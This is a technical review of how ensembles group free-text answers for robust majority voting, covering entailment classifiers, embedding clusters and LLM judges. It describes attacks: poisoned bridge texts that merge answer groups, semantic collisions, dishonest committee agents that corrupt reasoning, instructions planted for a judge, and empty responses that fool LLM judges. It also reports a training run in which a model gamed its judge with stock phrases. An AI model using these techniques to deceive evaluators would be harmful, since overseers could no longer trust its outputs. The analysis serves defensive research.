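*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* gives two earlier examples of two-way entailment separating accurate answers. It separated two descriptions of heating ice because they gave the steps in a different order, and two statements about mitochondria because one was more general.

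The same kind of test can score above 90% in one study and below 0.3 in another because the studies used different measures and different pairs of answers. A mean similarity does not show what share of the pairs a clusterer would separate. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar took answers as one model produced them, while Hoche and colleagues picked pairs to expose a suspected weakness that their own method is meant to fix. The shard models in an ensemble should answer in one format. If half of them answer with a name and half with a sentence, the classifier may split answers that agree into two groups.

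### Transitivity and hostile text

Accuracy on pairs doesn't measure how often the verdicts on three answers conflict. In *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) trained entailment models on the separate steps of two-step inferences, then tested them on the combined inference. For example, "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" entails "A boy was playing a guitar", which entails "A kid was playing a guitar". The combined inference goes directly from the first sentence to the last.

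The models were BERT, a widely used language model of the time, and an LSTM, an older type of network. Both did poorly on some combinations. When both steps of a chain hold, the combined inference must hold too. On these chains, three versions of BERT were right 66.3% to 100% of the time, and three versions of the LSTM 74.2% to 89.0%. In a clusterer, each error of this kind would produce a split.

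Performance was far worse when the first step held but the second did not. For example, "Someone remembered that a cat was playing with a device" does not entail that a boy was playing in the mud. On cases like this, the versions of BERT scored between 0.4% and 60.5% because they found an entailment where there was none. Such errors can create false matches, but two-way grouping would catch some of them, since a false match needs an error or a real entailment in each direction.

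Adding examples of combined inferences to the training data helped only with similar combinations. These results all cover one-way entailment in older models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current classifier would perform.

Newer language models are also inconsistent. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, concludes that language models lack consistency on transitivity. Its example, from 2022, is a question-answering model that answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether birds have feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) checked whether the probabilities that models assign to related statements obey logical rules. Consistency on transitivity often fell as models got larger in all three model families tested. The paper warns against reading this as evidence that larger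 models reason worse. The result is indirect evidence about clustering because it concerns probabilities, not verdicts on pairs of answers, but it suggests that a defender should not count on a larger judge to be transitive.

A poisoner would look for text on which the classifier fails. Yanaka and colleagues cite studies from 2018 to 2020 in which entailment models failed on deliberately difficult examples or relied on shallow cues, such as word overlap. A model that relies on word overlap may infer "Bob left" from "Jo knows that Ann or Bob left". In a vote, the answer "The capital is Paris or Lyon" shares nearly all its words with both "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Lyon". A classifier with this weakness might match it with both, and the linking rule would then put the whole vote into a single group.

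These older tests cannot show whether current classifiers can still be fooled this way. Either way, a certificate based on margins would have to rule out every such sentence in advance, and high accuracy on ordinary answers does not rule out any of them.

### Changing the order of the answers

The effect of answer order is easier to measure. *Functional Entropy* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether computer programs do the same thing, and groups them with a greedy procedure whose result can depend on their order. For 100 programming problems in each of four settings, the researchers shuffled each problem's ten sampled programs ten times and recomputed three uncertainty scores each time. Two of the scores used the groups, while the third used only the share of matching pairs, which the order cannot affect.

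Scores from different runs correlated strongly. The lowest correlation between any two runs was 0.83, and the minimum was at least 0.9 in ten of the twelve combinations of score and setting. The third score also varied between runs, with minimum correlations between 0.91 and 0.98, and this variation must come from the judge, which does not always give the same verdict on the same pair. The scores based on groups were about as stable as the third score in three of the four settings. They were clearly less stable only for Python programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where their minimum correlations were 0.83 and 0.88, against 0.91 for the third score.

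Order therefore seems to matter little on average for these scores, and the judge's randomness accounts for much of the variation. But an uncertainty score can stay almost the same while the winner changes. If groups of seven and four become groups of four, four and three, the score changes somewhat, but the vote goes from a clear win to a tie. Random shuffles also show only what usually happens, while a poisoner needs just one arrangement in which a single answer decides the result.

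A defender could shuffle the answers many times and return the group that wins most often. The result would depend less on chance, but this would not restore the certificate. In the eleven-model example, the poisoned set of answers splits 5–3–3 in every order.

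## Grouping answers by embedding distance

An entailment classifier reads answers two at a time, so its work grows quickly with the number of voters. An encoder, which turns text into an embedding, reads each answer once, so the answers from 500 shard models take 500 encoder runs. Comparing every pair of embeddings then takes almost no time. The clusterer still has to turn the distances into groups, and its method for doing so affects how much damage one poisoned answer can do.

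### Connected groups and balls

Suppose the program links two answers if the angle between their embeddings is at most a threshold θ. The answers and their links form a threshold graph. A connected component of this graph contains every answer that a chain of links can reach from any of its members, however long the chain. *HEDGE* groups answers into connected components, using entailment verdicts as links. A ball is a stricter kind of group, in which one member, the centre, lies within θ of every other member.

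Any two members of a ball are at most 2θ apart, because each is within θ of the centre. In a connected component of m answers, the chain between two members may run through all the others, so the two can be up to (m − 1)θ apart. Xu and Ounis prove that this bound cannot be improved. If m vectors lie along a circle at steps of exactly θ, each links only to its neighbours, but the first and last are (m − 1)θ apart, as long as this does not exceed 180 degrees.

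With the threshold Xu and Ounis use, 0.65 radians or about 37 degrees, two answers in the same ball can be at most 74 degrees apart. Two answers in a connected group of five can be up to 149 degrees apart. For six or more answers, the formula gives a limit above 180 degrees, the largest possible angle, so it excludes nothing. The guarantee therefore weakens as a connected group grows, although a larger group ought to be better evidence.

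Both kinds of group are set-dependent, so the 2k + 1 rule fails for them as it does for entailment groups. To get pointwise labels, a program could divide the embedding space into fixed cells before seeing any answers and label each answer with its cell. The margin rule would then hold, but two paraphrases on either side of a cell's edge would get different labels however close they were. Larger cells would split honest votes less often but merge more answers with different meanings. Even rounding errors can move an answer into a different cell. When Xu and Ounis encoded the same texts again with the same encoder, some coordinates differed by up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, and their cells were 10⁻⁶ wide.

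### One text between two groups

Suppose seven of eleven models answer Paris and four answer Lyon. For simplicity, let every Paris embedding point at 0 degrees and every Lyon embedding at 60 degrees, with a grouping threshold of 40 degrees. The program finds two groups and a margin of 3 votes, which appears to certify that changing one vote cannot change the result.

The poisoner replaces one Paris answer with a bridge text whose embedding points at 30 degrees. The bridge text links to all six remaining Paris answers and all four Lyon answers, so the eleven answers form one group. That group wins 11–0, and the program has to choose which of its answers to return.

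| Member of the group | Links to other members | Total angle to the other ten | Largest angle to any member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Paris answer | 6 | 270° | 60° |
| Each Lyon answer | 4 | 390° | 60° |
| The bridge text | 10 | 300° | 30° |

A rule that picks the best-connected member of the group returns the poisoned text, as does one that picks the group's centre, meaning the member with the smallest distance to its farthest neighbour. One changed vote therefore changes the output despite the margin of 3.

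Requiring each group to fit inside a ball with a radius of 40 degrees does not prevent this merge, because all ten other answers lie within 40 degrees of the poisoned bridge text. The requirement only stops longer chains. If Lyon were 90 degrees from Paris, two bridge texts at 30 and 60 degrees would connect them, but no ball of that radius could contain both cities.

Returning the member with the smallest total angle to the others gives a Paris answer here. For a bridge text directly between two tight groups, this holds whenever the larger group leads by at least two votes. The rule is much weaker when honest answers are scattered. Suppose each honest Paris answer lies 35 degrees from a common centre, in a direction unrelated to the others. Any two of them are then about 48 degrees apart, so none of them link at a threshold of 40 degrees. A poisoned text at the centre links to every one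 and joins them into a single group. It has both the most links and the smallest total angle, so both rules return it, even though all the other votes in the group come from honest models.

Returning the most common exact wording prevents this capture only if the honest models repeat a wording often enough. The attacker also needs a text that gives the user a different answer but has an embedding close to those of the honest answers.

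### How encoders place contradictory answers

Ordinary encoders already place some contradictory answers very close together, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Hoche and colleagues rewrote correct answers with only the key fact changed. Over 1,000 pairs of original and altered answers, a general-purpose sentence encoder gave a mean similarity of 0.91, an angle of about 25 degrees. Using a language model's internal states as embeddings was little better, with a mean of 0.87 for contradictory pairs that shared an ending, such as "is the capital".

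Negating a sentence can also barely change its embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about funding for scholars, which differ only in that one has "very well" after "may". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. This is a single example with one encoder, but it fits Hoche's averages, because in both cases a small edit reverses the meaning without changing the topic. The 60 degrees between Paris and Lyon in the worked example may therefore be too large, which would make the defender's task look easier than it is. With a loose threshold, the two cities could merge without any bridge text.

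For this job, Hoche and colleagues propose training an encoder that reads the question along with each answer. For each training question, they sampled many answers from a language model and had a second model mark them correct or incorrect. Training then moved the embeddings of correct answers to the same question closer together and moved those of incorrect answers away from them. In tests that used agreement between answers to predict errors, the encoder's mean score was 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

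This should reduce merges between a correct answer and an incorrect one. However, no training pair contains two different incorrect answers, so the encoder is not directly trained to avoid the merge of Lyon and Marseille described earlier. Hoche and colleagues check only that the encoder matches two wordings of the same wrong answer. In their example it does, with a similarity of 0.980.

### Texts written to look similar

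Attackers can also search for such texts deliberately. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) defines a "semantic collision" as an unrelated text that a model judges similar to a given one. Its researchers generated collisions against models that detect paraphrases, retrieve documents, suggest replies and summarise. Some of the collisions got past filters that look for unnatural language. The paper notes that a program for merging similar content would merge the attacker's text with the victim's. In the summarising task, the model picked the inserted text as the most relevant content, which closely resembles an attacker's answer being chosen to represent a cluster.

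Semantic caches store past questions with their answers and reuse a stored answer when the embedding of a new question is close enough. An attacker can plant an entry that later users' questions will match. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) argues that this weakness comes from the cache's purpose, because a cache needs similar questions to have similar keys, while resistance to collisions requires even similar inputs to have very different keys. Voting on free text faces the same conflict, because an encoder that groups paraphrases together can also group texts that only resemble paraphrases.

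The attacker in *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) knows the encoder and the matching rule but not the exact question a victim will ask, and a poisoner is in a similar position. The paper finds that valid and invalid matches overlap in similarity, so a threshold on similarity alone cannot separate them. The defence in *LaCache* (2026) requires each match to pass a second similarity check, on a lookahead computed for each question. The paper tests this defence on 500 samples from each of two attacks. The second check also uses a threshold, but an attacker must satisfy both checks at once.

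None of these attacks went through training data. A cache attacker submits the crafted text directly, while a poisoner has to make a shard model produce it in reply to the right question. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence is probably easier than training it to produce text with a precise embedding, but no source here measures the difference.

### A committee that checks distances

Xu and Ounis ran the fullest test of embedding distance as a safeguard for agreement. Their paper is a preprint, and its attackers are agents instructed to write misleading proposals, not models trained on poisoned shards. Some passages still describe a smaller pilot. For instance, the limitations section gives the sample size as the pilot's 40 attacks, although the scores come from 200.

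A committee of ten language-model agents, two of them dishonest, checks climate claims against supplied evidence. For each claim, every agent submits a proposal containing a verdict ("support", "refute" or "insufficient"), a confidence level, the evidence it cites and a written rationale. The protocol takes the largest group of proposals with the same verdict, which must have at least five members. Within that group, it links proposals whose embeddings are within 0.65 radians of each other and finds the largest connected component.

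If this component also has at least five members, the protocol records the verdict and a vector from the middle of the component. Otherwise, it may record the verdict alone if the verdict leads by at least one vote. At least five agents must sign either kind of record. Xu and Ounis call a signed record certified, but certification does not prove that the poisoner could not have changed the record.

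The written definition requires the component to be a ball, but the code tested only whether it was connected. Over 50 tasks, each run against a static and a rushing adversary, the protocol recorded a component in 73 rounds. Five of these components were not balls, so the guarantee that members lie within 2θ of each other (1.30 radians here) did not formally cover them. The widest of all 73 spanned 0.964 radians, and enforcing the ball rule hardly changed the main results.

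Those runs were an easy test, however, because the attackers had instructions to argue for a different verdict from the honest agents. The program therefore put them in a different verdict group before it measured any distances. In the runs with rushing adversaries, none of the 100 dishonest proposals shared the most common honest verdict. Xu and Ounis withdrew their earlier claim that the distance check had kept attackers out for this reason.

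The one wrong result in these runs was the tie-break capture described earlier. Forcing the tie took two dishonest votes, while winning outright would have taken three. The distance check did not prevent this because all five proposals on the attackers' side lay within the threshold of each other. The protocol therefore recorded them as a valid component, although two were dishonest. Only the fallback route checked the winning group's lead, and the protocol tried the distance route first.

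The fix applies the lead requirement to both routes. Stricter requirements make the protocol decide fewer tasks:

| Minimum lead on both routes | Tasks decided, static adversary | Tasks decided, rushing adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None on the distance route (original) | 90% | 92% |
| 1 vote | 88% | 92% |
| 2 votes | 86% | 84% |
| 3 votes | 72% | 64% |

With a lead of one, no recorded verdict differed from the most common honest one, but zero errors in 50 tasks is compatible with a true error rate of up to 5.8%. A guarantee needs a lead of three, one more than the number of dishonest agents. Xu and Ounis guarantee only the most common verdict among the eight honest agents. A partition ensemble needs a lead of 2k + 1 = 5 votes against k = 2 poisoned shards because a poisoning certificate guarantees the answer the ensemble would have given on clean data, when the two corrupted shards would also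 have voted, possibly for the runner-up.

### Why distance adds nothing to a verdict count

Xu and Ounis also prove what they call a containment lemma. Let n be the number of agents and f the number that may be dishonest. If a component has more than (n + f)/2 members, most honest agents must hold its verdict. But in that case, the verdict's lead in the plain count is already greater than f.

With n = 10 and f = 2, the component needs at least seven members. All of them share a verdict, so at most three agents can hold any other, and the shared verdict leads by at least four votes. Counting verdicts alone would also have accepted this result. Measuring distances therefore never lets a protocol that demands a guarantee decide a task that counting verdicts would leave undecided. In the experiments, the two methods decided the same tasks.

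The lemma's guarantee depends on the agents choosing from three fixed verdicts, which are pointwise labels, and does not require distances. In a free-text vote without such labels, the groups have to come from the distances, so the guarantee does not apply.

The protocol also kept fewer honest proposals when it selected a component (64.75%) than when it kept the whole verdict group (73.25%). The center of the selected component was about 5.4 degrees from the center of all the honest proposals, compared with about 4.3 degrees for the whole group. Leaving out honest proposals reduced accuracy more than leaving out dishonest ones improved it.

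### Attacks that keep the verdict and corrupt the reasoning

Xu and Ounis then wrote attacks that would reach the distance check. Each dishonest agent gave the same verdict as the honest plurality and cited only real evidence, but corrupted the reasoning. In a scope shift, the agent quietly widened or narrowed the conclusion, for example by changing a time span or strengthening a weak causal claim. In a reasoning substitution, it replaced the argument with one the evidence did not support. Xu and Ounis also instructed some agents to imitate the style of the honest proposals.

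The pilot used 10 tasks and 40 attacks, ten of each type, with GPT-4o-mini as the attacker.

| Attack | Within 0.65 radians of the honest centre | Admitted to the recorded component |
|---|---|---|
| Scope shift, own style | 60% | 100% |
| Scope shift, imitating honest style | 90% | 100% |
| Reasoning substitution, own style | 30% | 70% |
| Reasoning substitution, imitating honest style | 40% | 80% |

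The distance check admitted between 70% and 100% of each type. The recorded component contained at least one corrupted proposal in all ten rounds for both styles. A plain verdict count would have admitted every attack.

Many reasoning substitutions lay too far from the honest centre but still joined the honest group, because they linked to an honest proposal on its edge. This is the chain effect, though the comparison with the protocol's ball is inexact. The protocol centres a ball on one of the proposals, while the honest centre is a calculated point. Enforcing a ball would do little against scope shifts, most of which lay near the honest centre.

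When Xu and Ounis lowered the distance threshold from 0.85 to 0.45 radians, the share of attacks admitted rose from 85% to 100%, and the share of honest proposals retained fell from 73.8% to 37.5%. The smaller threshold produced fewer links, so the distance route failed more often and the protocol fell back on the whole verdict group without any filter. A free-text ensemble has no verdict group to fall back on, so a smaller threshold would split its honest votes instead.

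A language-model judge that did not know which agents were honest scored each proposal from 0 to 10 on how well the evidence supported it. It gave 32% of these attacks a score of 4 or below, compared with 2% of honest proposals. One admitted attack paired the verdict "refute" with a rationale that the evidence supported the claim. No human checked the judge's scores.

### Comparing ways to spot a corrupted proposal

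Xu and Ounis compared the encoder with four alternatives on the same types of attack. Their word-overlap test measured how much a proposal's vocabulary overlapped with the words that appeared in more than half of the other proposals. A similar test compared the evidence cited. GPT-4o, as the LLM judge, rated how well the evidence supported each rationale. The entailment model checked each sentence of the rationale for contradictions with the cited evidence, rather than testing whether two answers entail each other.

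In the table, the first number is the chance that the method rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random honest proposal, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The percentage is the share of attacks caught when the method wrongly flags 5% of honest proposals. The ranges cover both attacks that imitate the style of honest proposals and attacks that don't.

| Method | Scope shift | Reasoning substitution | Sample |
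|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.62–0.63; 0–2% | 0.72–0.74; 6–8% | 200 attacks, 400 honest |
| Word overlap | 0.87–0.90; 38–40% | 0.96–0.98; 68–80% | 200 attacks, 400 honest |
| Shared evidence | 0.57; 0% | 0.55–0.61; 0% | 200 attacks, 400 honest |
| LLM judge | 0.78–0.81; 10–30% | 0.86–0.88; 40–50% | 40 attacks, 40 honest |
| Entailment model | 0.65; 25% | 0.65; 5% | 40 attacks, 80 honest |

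Word overlap beat the encoder on every type of attack, although the encoder had been specially trained to resist dishonest agents and had scored 0.9946 on an earlier test in which the attacks changed the verdict. Xu and Ounis attribute the reversal to encoders learning to ignore differences in wording, which leads them to treat a scope shift as a rewording of the same idea. Replacing "in some regions" with "everywhere" changes the set of words but hardly changes the topic.

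The results for the LLM judge and the entailment model come from the pilot and are less precise than the others. The judge's results are also partly circular, because the same model assessed how harmful the attacks were.

The attackers did not know about the word-overlap test. Xu and Ounis acknowledge that someone could defeat it by copying the honest vocabulary and reversing how the words relate, but they did not test this. The shared vocabulary also depends on every proposal in the round, so a poisoned proposal can change how the others are judged. Grouping answers in a vote by word overlap would leave the 2k + 1 rule without a proof, as grouping them by distance does.

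### How far apart honest answers lie

The encoder failed largely because honest proposals differed from each other about as much as attacks differed from them. For the pilot's 80 honest proposals, the median angle to the centre of the honest group was 0.528 radians, and the 90th percentile was 0.992. The four types of attack had medians between 0.58 and 0.85, so any threshold that kept 90% of honest proposals would also admit more than half of each type of attack. The protocol's threshold of 0.65 radians excluded more than a tenth of the honest proposals. Over the full 50 tasks, the 90th percentile was 0.94, so the problem remained.

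Xu and Ounis relate this to known attacks on distributed machine learning, in which a few participants send corrupted updates. These updates can be atypical, as long as they stay within the natural variation among honest ones.

They also claim that no filter of any kind can work on agents this varied. Their own comparison contradicts this, because word overlap caught 38% to 80% of the attacks while flagging 5% of honest proposals. Their evidence supports the claim only for embedding distance, and probably for the LLM judge as they used it.

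How widely honest answers spread depends heavily on their format. In another small test, eight honest agents and two attackers worked on eight tasks in each of three formats. The attackers kept the verdict, but their instructions were cruder than in the earlier attacks.

| Format | Honest median | Honest 90th percentile | Attack median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and free-text rationale | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 |
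| Verdict and fixed fields, no prose | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 |
| Short answer of at most six words | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 |

The median angle between an honest answer and the centre was about twenty times smaller for short answers than for free text, while the attacks' angles stayed the same. With short answers, the typical attack was well outside the range of 90% of honest answers. But the 90th percentile fell by only about a third, so one honest answer in ten was still at least 25 degrees from the centre. A tight threshold might split these answers into separate groups.

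Xu and Ounis note that a median distance of 0.020 radians means the honest texts are nearly identical, so comparing strings would work as well as using an encoder. A defender who can limit answers to six words largely removes the need for embeddings. The distance between answers from real shard models is unknown.

A stored group centre might still help check the text that a system returns. Xu and Ounis built 350 statements about what committees had concluded, 150 faithful and 200 corrupted, and measured each one's distance from the stored centre of its group. The distance separated faithful from corrupted statements with a score of 0.741 and caught 21% of the corrupted ones at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The score was higher for substituted reasoning (0.770) than for scope shifts (0.617). In a vote, the same check on the chosen representative would miss most captures, and a poisoned text at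 the centre of its group would pass easily.

### A certificate that includes a clustering filter

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines clustering by embedding with a robustness certificate. The attacker changes words in the prompt rather than the training data, and the method clusters altered copies of the prompt rather than answers. The paper is still useful here because clustering determines which votes count.

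The method makes 1,000 copies of a sentence. In each copy, it keeps a random selection of the words and replaces the others with similar ones. A clustering program groups the copies by embedding and keeps only the largest cluster. A language model then labels each remaining copy, and the majority label becomes the final answer. Wang and colleagues certify how many words an attacker could change without affecting that label.

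Their bound rests on the copies that the attack does not touch. Let n be the number of words, s the number each copy keeps and d the number the attacker changes. The chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word is at most

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. A copy that keeps none of the changed words is the same as before, so the model gives it the same label. No label's share of the votes can therefore move by more than γΔ, where γ, between 0 and 1, is the highest chance that a copy with a changed word gets a different label. The leading label stays ahead if its lead is more than 2γΔ.

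This argument holds for a vote over all the copies, but the algorithm counts only the votes in the largest cluster. An unchanged copy keeps its label under attack, but its vote may not count if a different cluster becomes the largest.

For example, suppose a sentence has 20 words and each copy keeps two. Of the 1,000 copies, 510 fall into one cluster, which the model labels positive, and 490 into another, which it labels negative. The filter discards the second cluster, so the vote is unanimous, and the formula certifies the label against five changed words even with γ at its maximum of 1. But changing one word can affect about 100 copies, and if 11 of them move to the second cluster, the sizes become 499 and 501. The filter then discards the positive copies, and the vote becomes unanimously negative. Without the filter, the original lead would have been 2%, too small to certify the label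 against even one changed word.

Wang and colleagues have a second theorem about clustering, but it assumes that the filter raises the share of the leading label and lowers every other share, which makes the formula give a larger number. The theorem doesn't show that the formula is valid for filtered votes. Neither theorem has a term for a filter that discards the wrong copies, so the certificate does not account for errors in clustering.

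Another filter, mentioned in the description of the experiments, keeps copies whose embeddings are close enough to the original sentence. It checks each copy separately, which rules out the reversal in the example. But the attacker can still affect which copies pass by changing the sentence they are compared with, and the proof doesn't cover this either.

Two other steps weaken the guarantee. In practice, Wang and colleagues replace γ with the leading label's share of the votes, which assumes independence that an attacker may violate. The proof also requires the replacement words to depend only on the words a copy keeps, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces.

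Clustering reportedly raised the average number of certified word changes modestly, from 1.51 to 1.58 on film reviews, from 3.38 to 3.51 on news articles and from 1.05 to 1.16 on maths problems. These gains come from applying the formula to the filtered votes, a step that neither theorem justifies.

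## Asking a language model to group the answers

A general-purpose language model can group the answers itself. It can take the question into account, compare a one-word answer with a full sentence, and follow an instruction to ignore irrelevant details. Entailment classifiers and encoders are weak at all of this. But the language model receives its instructions and the answers in the same prompt, so an answer written by a poisoner can influence how the model behaves.

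### Three kinds of prompt

The simplest prompt compares two answers. *Propaganda AI* gives GPT-4o-mini the question and both answers, asks for one of the three entailment verdicts, then repeats the call with the answers swapped. Checking every pair in both directions takes N(N − 1) calls for N answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* tested on only a random fifth of one large question set, partly because this kind of grouping needs so many calls.

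A second design puts all the answers in one prompt. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) ask the judge for a list of group numbers, one per answer. If the first two answers name Paris and the third names Berlin, the correct reply is 0, 0, 1. In *SCE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) also use a single prompt, but their judge reports, for each answer, how many others mean the same thing, and the program ranks the answers by these counts.

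Zhang and colleagues compared their single prompt with pairwise prompting on a task that uses agreement between answers to spot false sentences in 238 short biographies. The single prompt scored 91.43 out of 100, compared with 91.29 for pairwise prompting, and took about a hundredth of the time. The single prompt was therefore about as accurate on ordinary answers, but the test didn't include anyone trying to mislead the judge.

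The third design does not group the answers. In Universal Self-Consistency (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023), the model reads all the numbered answers and replies with the number of the one most consistent with the majority. This can work even when no two answers agree completely. In one example, every answer is a different list of names, and the model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others. With eight answers per question, the method got 90.2% of a set of school maths problems right, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary vote on the extracted final numbers.

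| Design | Calls for N answers | N = 11 | N = 500 | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, all pairs in both directions | N(N − 1) | 110 | 249,500 | A verdict for each ordered pair |
| Pairwise, first-member rule | 2(N − 1) to N(N − 1) | 20 to 110 | 998 to 249,500 | Verdicts for some pairs |
| Whole list | 1 | 1 | 1 | A group number or count for each answer |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 1 | 1 | 1 | The number of one answer |

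Grouping 500 answers in a single call is still theoretical. All the answers must fit in one prompt, and Chen and colleagues tested at most 16 answers, Zhang and colleagues at most 15. When Chen and colleagues went from 8 answers to 16, their method agreed with the counted vote less often, and its accuracy on the school maths problems fell. They suggest that the models had trouble with long prompts and counted imperfectly. Current models handle long prompts much better than those of 2023, but a vote among 50 or 500 shard models would still involve many more answers than either group tested.

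Universal Self-Consistency also gives no vote count. It returns only the number of the chosen answer, whether the ensemble is unanimous or splits 4–4–3, so there is no margin for the 2k + 1 rule to use. Chen and colleagues list the missing measure of confidence as a limitation, and suggest that the model could supply one by grouping the answers and comparing pairs.

### Four sources of error

A judge may misread the meaning of an answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of programs that grade answers while a model trains. In one of these studies, a language model compared answers to maths problems with the correct solution. It accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones. In a vote, a false rejection can split answers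 that mean the same thing, and a false acceptance can merge answers that differ. The rule-based checker made only the first kind of error, as exact matching does, while the language model made both. Some trained judges reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. One that Gupta and Joshi cite accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

The order of the answers can also affect the judge's choice. Chen and colleagues put the answers in five random orders and found that accuracy on the school maths problems varied little, with a mean of 89.7% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But the judge could pick a different answer to the same question in each order and still have a stable overall score, if its gains and losses cancelled out. A certificate depends on whether the choice on a single question changes.

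The program that reads the judge's reply can also introduce errors. The pseudocode in *Propaganda AI* counts a verdict as positive if the reply contains the substring "entailment", so a reply of "There is no entailment" would be recorded as positive. The prompt asks for a single word, so this should be rare with ordinary answers, but a poisoned answer that led the judge to explain its verdict would make it more likely. The same code stores each reply and reuses it whenever the identical prompt comes up, which keeps verdicts consistent but repeats any mistake.

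Lists have a different parsing problem. If the judge returns ten group numbers for eleven answers, every number after the missing one may be matched to the wrong answer. A program can check the list's length, but it must then handle lists that fail the check.

The fourth source of error is an answer that contains instructions to the judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, concludes that attackers can manipulate a judge by planting text in the material it evaluates. These instructions do not have to resemble any honest answer, so the poisoner can write them without knowing the other models' answers.

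### Answers that match everything

A text can also fool a judge without giving it any instructions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run failed. They rewarded a model whenever a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, found that its answer agreed with a reference answer. The model stopped solving problems and wrote only stock phrases for introducing a solution, because the judge kept accepting them.

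Zhao and colleagues then tested ten responses with no content. Some were punctuation marks or a blank space, and the others were stock openings. Each judge was given the question, the reference answer and one of these responses, and had to judge whether the response agreed with the reference. The correct verdict was always no, and the table shows how often each judge answered yes, both averaged over the ten responses and five question sets and for the worst combination of response and question set.

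| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary judge training | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training that included empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last two rows show the results of the repair. Ordinary judge training used 160,000 graded answers. For the final version, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences cut from longer solutions, all marked wrong. Ordinary training produced most of the improvement, and the extra examples removed most of the remaining errors. The repaired judge also agreed with human graders more closely than the original model did. None of the ten test responses appeared in the extra examples, but they were the same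 kind of text, so the near-zero rates are weak evidence that the judge would resist other kinds of attack.

High accuracy on normal answers does not rule out this weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested six small judges on 1,000 of a model's responses, half of them correct, and found balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) between 0.933 and 0.988. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.987, yet it accepted up to 31.0% of the empty responses in Zhao's test. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but one would expect this difference if the judge learned to grade plausible attempts and had rarely seen anything else.

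Gupta and Joshi summarise two other studies of attacks on judges. In one, researchers searched the judge's probable outputs for short texts that would produce a yes, and pushed the false-positive rate above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi treat these rates as an upper bound. When the researchers appended realistic text to responses, the rates were 27.5% to 58% on judges built from Llama models and at most 23% on those built from Qwen and Gemma models. In the other study, simple patterns fooled up to 77.9% of the time judges that write out a verdict, but did not fool judges that only compute a score.

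These experiments tested whether a response agrees with a reference, which is close to testing whether a poisoned answer means the same as an honest one. An answer that a judge accepts against any reference would be a bridge text between all the groups. This attack is also easier than the one in the previous section, where the crafted embedding had to lie between two particular groups of honest answers. Zhao's ten responses worked on many unrelated questions without any adjustment. They are short and fixed, which probably makes them easy to teach to a shard model.

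Even a modest error rate could be enough. Suppose six honest models answer Paris, four answer Lyon and a poisoned one gives an empty response. The program asks the judge about each pair once and links the pairs it accepts. If the judge wrongly accepts the empty response 12.6% of the time, independently for each honest answer, the chance that it matches at least one Paris answer and at least one Lyon answer is

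(1 − 0.874⁶) × (1 − 0.874⁴) ≈ 0.55 × 0.42 ≈ 23%.

With the repaired judge's rate of 0.1%, the chance is about one in 40,000. Real verdicts are not independent, however. For example, if all the Paris answers have the same wording, a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same input accepts all of them or none. Requiring acceptance in both directions should also lower the risk. The calculation still shows why linked groups are fragile, since one mistake on each side is enough to join them.

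This can affect Zhang and colleagues' ranking even without groups. If the judge accepts the empty response as a match for every honest answer, the empty response ranks first with ten matches, while each Paris answer has six and each Lyon answer has four. A language model in their system then writes a new answer from the top-ranked ones, which could put a sentence from a poisoned answer into the output even if honest answers ranked higher.

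### How much one poisoned answer can affect

The three designs differ most in how many judgements a single poisoned answer can reach. With pairwise prompts and eleven answers, there are 55 pairs, and a poisoned answer appears in ten of them. If the judge is repeatable, the other 45 verdicts are the same as they would have been without the attack. More generally, k poisoned answers can reach

k(N − 1) − k(k − 1)/2

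pairs out of N(N − 1)/2. For one poisoned answer among 500, that is 499 of 124,750 pairs, or 0.4%.

In a single prompt, the poisoned answer can affect all 55 relations, because the judge reads it before grouping anything. Suppose the honest answers are again six for Paris and four for Lyon. A poisoned answer that confused the judge could lead it to put the six Paris answers in six separate groups, and Lyon would win. With pairwise prompts and the linking rule, this can't happen if the judge matches the Paris answers with each other, because it compares them without seeing the poisoned answer. The poisoner can still merge the Paris group with Lyon's.

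The first-member rule gives up part of this protection. If the poisoned answer comes first and the judge matches it with three of the Paris answers, those three join its group. The other three form a second group, and the poisoned group ties with Lyon at 4–4. The judge's verdicts on pairs of honest answers have not changed, but the program never requests the verdicts that would have kept the Paris answers together.

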